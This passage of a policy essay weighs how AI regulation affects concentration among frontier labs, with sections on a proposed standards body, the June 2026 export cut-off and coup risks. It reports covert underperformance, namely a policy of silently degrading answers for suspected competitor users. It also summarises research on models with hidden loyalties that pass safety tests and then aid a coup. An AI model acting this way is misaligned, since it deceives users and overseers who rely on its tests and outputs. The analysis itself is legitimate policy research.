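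SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for auditors. Its working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, especially if open-source developers don't help write the standards. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the first round of evaluations, but SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough.

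The people being considered to lead the body do not suggest that it would be hostile to startups. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner who advised the Trump White House on AI, and David Friedberg, a venture investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The labs had not formally approached everyone under consideration. The choice of leaders also matters less than the rules on who votes, who pays and who can appeal, and the membership rules were still undecided.

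Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. SAFA would have no such legal power over developers, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan does not set out how SAFA would enforce its standards. SAFA could still affect rivals indirectly if hospitals bought only from developers that met its standards, or if courts treated those standards as the measure of reasonable care. If SAFA also became the usual judge of auditors' qualifications, the three labs would help decide who may audit their competitors.

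FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs may have contributed, but so did the financial crisis, mergers and brokers moving into advisory businesses that FINRA does not regulate. FINRA's board has separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and more public members than industry members. SAFA could copy this board structure and publish its criteria for auditors, which would answer much of Gomez's objection and keep common standards.

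SAFA's most important decision for entrants may be how it defines a frontier model. If the definition covers any model as capable as the best closed model of December 2026, and open-weight models stay four to ten months behind, they will cross that threshold between April and October 2027. A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep exempting them, which fits Amodei's promise not to constrain companies that are catching up. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. For such dangers, a fixed threshold is safer, even though it will eventually cover small developers. Public funding for their tests would reduce the advantage this gives incumbents.

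## Whether lasting concentration is itself a harm

Critics usually assume it would be bad if a rule left fewer AI labs, but they have several different harms in mind. Customers might pay more and have less choice, or depend on suppliers who can cut them off. Outsiders might find it harder to examine the models, and one fault might affect everyone at once. Whoever controls the models might also gain dangerous political power.

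### Prices and choice

With fewer competitors, a lab can charge more before its customers leave. Open-weight models are an important part of that competition. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, compared July 2026 prices for work in which customers send a model nine times as much text as they get back. The median leading open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper.

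Many customers would save less than that, because a weaker model may need more attempts at a task or fail at it. The comparison also doesn't show how much OpenAI would raise its prices if the open models disappeared.

Some customers want models that the largest labs have little reason to offer, such as one that works well in a small country's language or runs on computers with no internet connection. If the specialist developers that serve them close, these customers may find no substitute at any price.

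### Dependence and the cut-off of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving technology to foreigners, and it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

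Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the cut-off also strengthened the EU's campaign for technological independence.

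The cut-off resulted from a government's decision, not from market structure. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter to ten American labs. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A wider choice of American suppliers would therefore have done little to protect a European customer. A supplier in another country, or an open-weight model on the customer's own computers, would have kept working.

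Market structure affected how much the cut-off hurt customers. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Customers with similarly simple tasks could switch to one of those models, but those who needed the full ability of Fable or Mythos probably had no equal substitute.

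A cost-raising rule would increase this kind of dependence mainly by driving out foreign or open-weight developers. Few foreign developers are based outside China. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power. Cohere and the French company Mistral are among the few prominent developers of large models elsewhere.

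In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (2026), Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, usefully tests dependence by asking whether a customer could keep its system running if a provider shut off its services. Cohere sells models that pass this test, so Gomez has a commercial interest in it. He also wants democracies to back a few "champions" rather than spread their money widely. The champions' customers would still depend on a small group for new models, although nobody could switch off the copies they already had.

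Better laws might reduce the danger even if the number of labs stayed the same. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the June restrictions. They cite legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A statute could set published criteria and allow appeals, but Congress could still write one that excluded foreigners.

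### Outside scrutiny

A lab's competitors have the expertise to find faults in its models and a reason to publicise them. If each competitor has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 percent with five competitors and 51 percent with two.

University researchers can also scrutinize the models, but they need access to them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities are essentially unable to use state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

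His main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that users weren't told, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The criticism might have been less effective if the critics had depended on Anthropic for their research and had no other supplier.

However, scrutiny also depends on whether labs allow outside testing. Ten labs that all refuse it may reveal less than two that must admit independent evaluators. An audit requirement could increase scrutiny even if it drove out a few small developers, provided the auditors published enough for others to check their work.

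### Shared failures

If every hospital uses the same AI model, a fault in it can reach all of them on the same day. Suppose there are 100 hospitals, each using one model, and any model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, one hospital a year is affected, however many models there are. But if all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are affected together. If they split equally among ten independent models, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one group of ten is affected, and almost no chance that all of them are. Ten failures are easier to handle because the other 90 hospitals can take patients.

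A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and disrupted airlines and hospitals. There is less direct evidence about AI models. Gomez warns against a "single point of failure", but he argues from a general principle of computer science, not from a study of AI failures.

Counting companies can also overstate how independent their models are. Two startups that adapt the same Qwen model may inherit the same flaw, and a lab that trains its model on another lab's outputs may inherit flaws from that lab's model. Closing one of the two startups would remove a competitor but hardly increase the risk of a shared failure.

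### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. A coup today requires soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace these people.

They describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could staff the army and government with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass its safety tests and help with a coup after the military had adopted it. Or a few people at a company or in government could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and attack computer networks.

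Concentration matters most for the last route, since nobody can have exclusive access to abilities that several rival labs also have. It also matters for secret loyalties. If an army bought its systems from three independent suppliers and one had tampered with its models, the other two could help detect or resist the attempt, so Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Having more suppliers would not stop a head of state with full control of the army from misusing AI.

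No one has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is reasoning about what future systems could do. The possible harm is so large that even a small probability matters, but it is hard to estimate how much that probability would rise if six leading labs became four. A fall from two to one would be more worrying, because it would remove the last competitor with comparable systems. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for secret loyalties. An audit law could therefore lower the risk of a coup through secret loyalties while slightly raising the risk from having fewer labs.

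### The security case for fewer labs

The concentration that worries these critics could also prevent other disasters. Each lab with a dangerous model is another place where staff can make a mistake, a spy can steal the model or a customer can misuse it. If each lab had an independent 2 percent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 6 percent with three labs and 18 percent with ten.

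That advantage shrinks if thieves try harder when there are fewer targets. If the chance of theft tripled to 6 percent at each of the three remaining labs, the chance of at least one theft would be 17 percent, nearly the same as with ten labs.

Fewer labs can also be easier to control. In June, the US government cut off hundreds of millions of people from two models by writing to one company. It couldn't have done that with Kimi K3 once others had copies of the weights. This power made foreign customers vulnerable, but it would be valuable if a model turned out to be truly dangerous.

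But a government may hesitate to use this power against a company that everyone relies on. If most banks and hospitals run on one lab's model, withdrawing that model could itself cause a disaster. Inspectors might find problems more easily in a concentrated industry and then be less able to act on them.

If other developers publish open-weight models, limiting the number of closed labs only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Defenders could use those months to fix security flaws in software.

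### One Western project or several

The strongest version of the security case is for merging the leading labs in the United States and its allies into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how such a merger would affect racing, power and security. Forethought, a research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls the overall effect very unclear but guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

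A single project would end racing between Western labs, although teams within it might still compete. The benefit might be modest, because governments could also restrain several labs through regulation. Competition can improve safety if labs publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or if customers can recognise a safer product.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a larger lead and use it to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might also pool its resources, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. An American government that had justified pooling as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

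A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could spend more on each, but it would also attract more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had together. Forethought thinks the US government could probably protect several projects well enough, but admits its researchers are not security experts.

The paper doubts a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose wrongdoing. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, whereas a lab with competitors loses business if it refuses to sell. The project would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Legislators could require it to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them, but it might ignore that requirement once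 it became powerful.

This conclusion depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI itself is. Forethought put the risk of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) at less than 10 percent. Someone who thought this risk was much higher, and that merging projects would reduce it, could reasonably favour a single project.

The argument against a merger applies only partly to cost-raising rules, because none of the laws examined earlier would reduce the West to a single lab. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

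### How much concentration a rule adds

Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. He points to the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He thinks open weights help only a little, because they shift power towards whoever has the most chips to run the models, which is roughly the same group of labs, perhaps plus the hardware makers. Amodei runs one of those labs, so the argument serves his interests, but others without that interest accept much of it.

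Zeytoon-Nejad adds that AI systems can improve as people use them, which gives a lab with many customers a further advantage. Konwinski agrees that the full cost of a new frontier model runs into the billions, and that chips, talent and the best models are becoming concentrated in a few companies.

Konwinski disagrees with Amodei about whether this outcome is avoidable. He notes that telecommunications and computing companies could have turned the early internet into a closed system, but it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols and a web that anyone could build on without permission. David Sacks, who charges that strict rules would eliminate open-source models, likewise assumes that those models would otherwise spread AI more widely.

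The comparison with the internet supports open access better than it supports the hope that there will be many frontier labs. Anyone can follow an internet protocol at almost no cost, but a lab must pay for enormous amounts of computing to match the frontier. Konwinski wants a research commons with its own computing, public and philanthropic money, and access to leading models, rather than "openness at all costs". He expects that even then it will have less money than the largest labs, and hopes it will find methods they overlook.

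Much of the concentration predates the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI were already far ahead of most developers when California's law took effect in January 2026. The earlier estimate for complying with all three state laws was $6.2 million a year. If training costs still grew 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a $1.5 billion run would rise by that amount in less than two days.

High training costs do not necessarily leave only one lab, though. Forethought notes that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its training costs. A rule could therefore matter if it were expensive enough to bring revenue below that threshold, but the present state laws are not that expensive.

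Governments could also use rules to reduce concentration. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would help them catch up, but it would also give more groups access to powerful models and increase the risk of theft.

### How quickly followers catch up

A lead built on one model does not last long at present. Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capability index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in July 2026. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, chose and published those results, so they probably overstate the model's performance.

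Even with a short lag, open models can keep matching the previous generation of closed models without ever taking the lead. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

Some advances also take longer to copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found in 2025 that open models had not matched OpenAI's o1 on one set of machine-learning tasks 11 months after o1 appeared. This evidence covers a single benchmark and an earlier generation of models, so it counts for less than the broader measurements of 2026.

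Followers can also match a lab's models while the lab keeps its customers and chips. Anthropic's rise past OpenAI is a poor guide to followers' chances, because Anthropic already had rich backers and frontier models.

A rule lengthens the lag between leaders and followers only if it delays followers more. If only the followers had to wait three months for an auditor, the average lag would grow from four months to seven.

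The past lag may also be a poor guide to the future if AI takes over most AI research. If progress became three times as fast, a four-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead does now. Forethought fears that the leading project could then improve its own research systems quickly enough to gain a decisive advantage, although it thinks outside oversight and cheap access to nearly equal models could prevent this. A small increase in concentration just before such a speed-up would matter more than the same increase in 2026.

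### Weighing a delay against a lasting position

Legislators can repeal a rule and end the delay it causes, although people who needed a delayed medicine cannot get that time back. Ending a lab's dominance may be much harder. But a catastrophe caused by AI could also be permanent, so caution about irreversible outcomes is a reason both for and against a rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the future benefits of AI are worth 1,000 units. A catastrophe would destroy all of them, and permanent control by a few labs would destroy 300. A rule delays AI by a year, which reduces those benefits by 10 units.

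If the rule covers every developer, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent control by 4 points. If it exempts small developers, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1.7 points, because some of them have dangerous models, but raises the chance of permanent control by only half a point.

| Effect, in invented units | Rule for everyone | Rule with an exemption |
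|---|---|---|
| One year's delay | −10 | −10 |
| Lower chance of catastrophe | +20 | +17 |
| Higher chance of permanent control by a few labs | −12 | −1.5 |
| Total | −2 | +5.5 |

If the rule for everyone raises the chance of permanent control by about 3.3 percentage points, it breaks even. Even with no effect on concentration, it could at best break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 1 point. Nobody has measured either probability for a real law, and people will disagree about whether permanent control should count as a loss of 300 units, 50 or 900.

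The result depends on whether the rule's effect on the market can be reversed. If legislators reviewed the rule for everyone after a year and could still undo half of the added chance of permanent control, the harm from that chance would fall from 12 units to 6 and the total would rise to +4. They would need to see the problem early, perhaps by tracking how far followers lag behind the leaders. If the lag grew from four months to twelve, they would have reason to relax the rule for followers, but would first have to check whether the rule or the rising cost of computing had caused the change.
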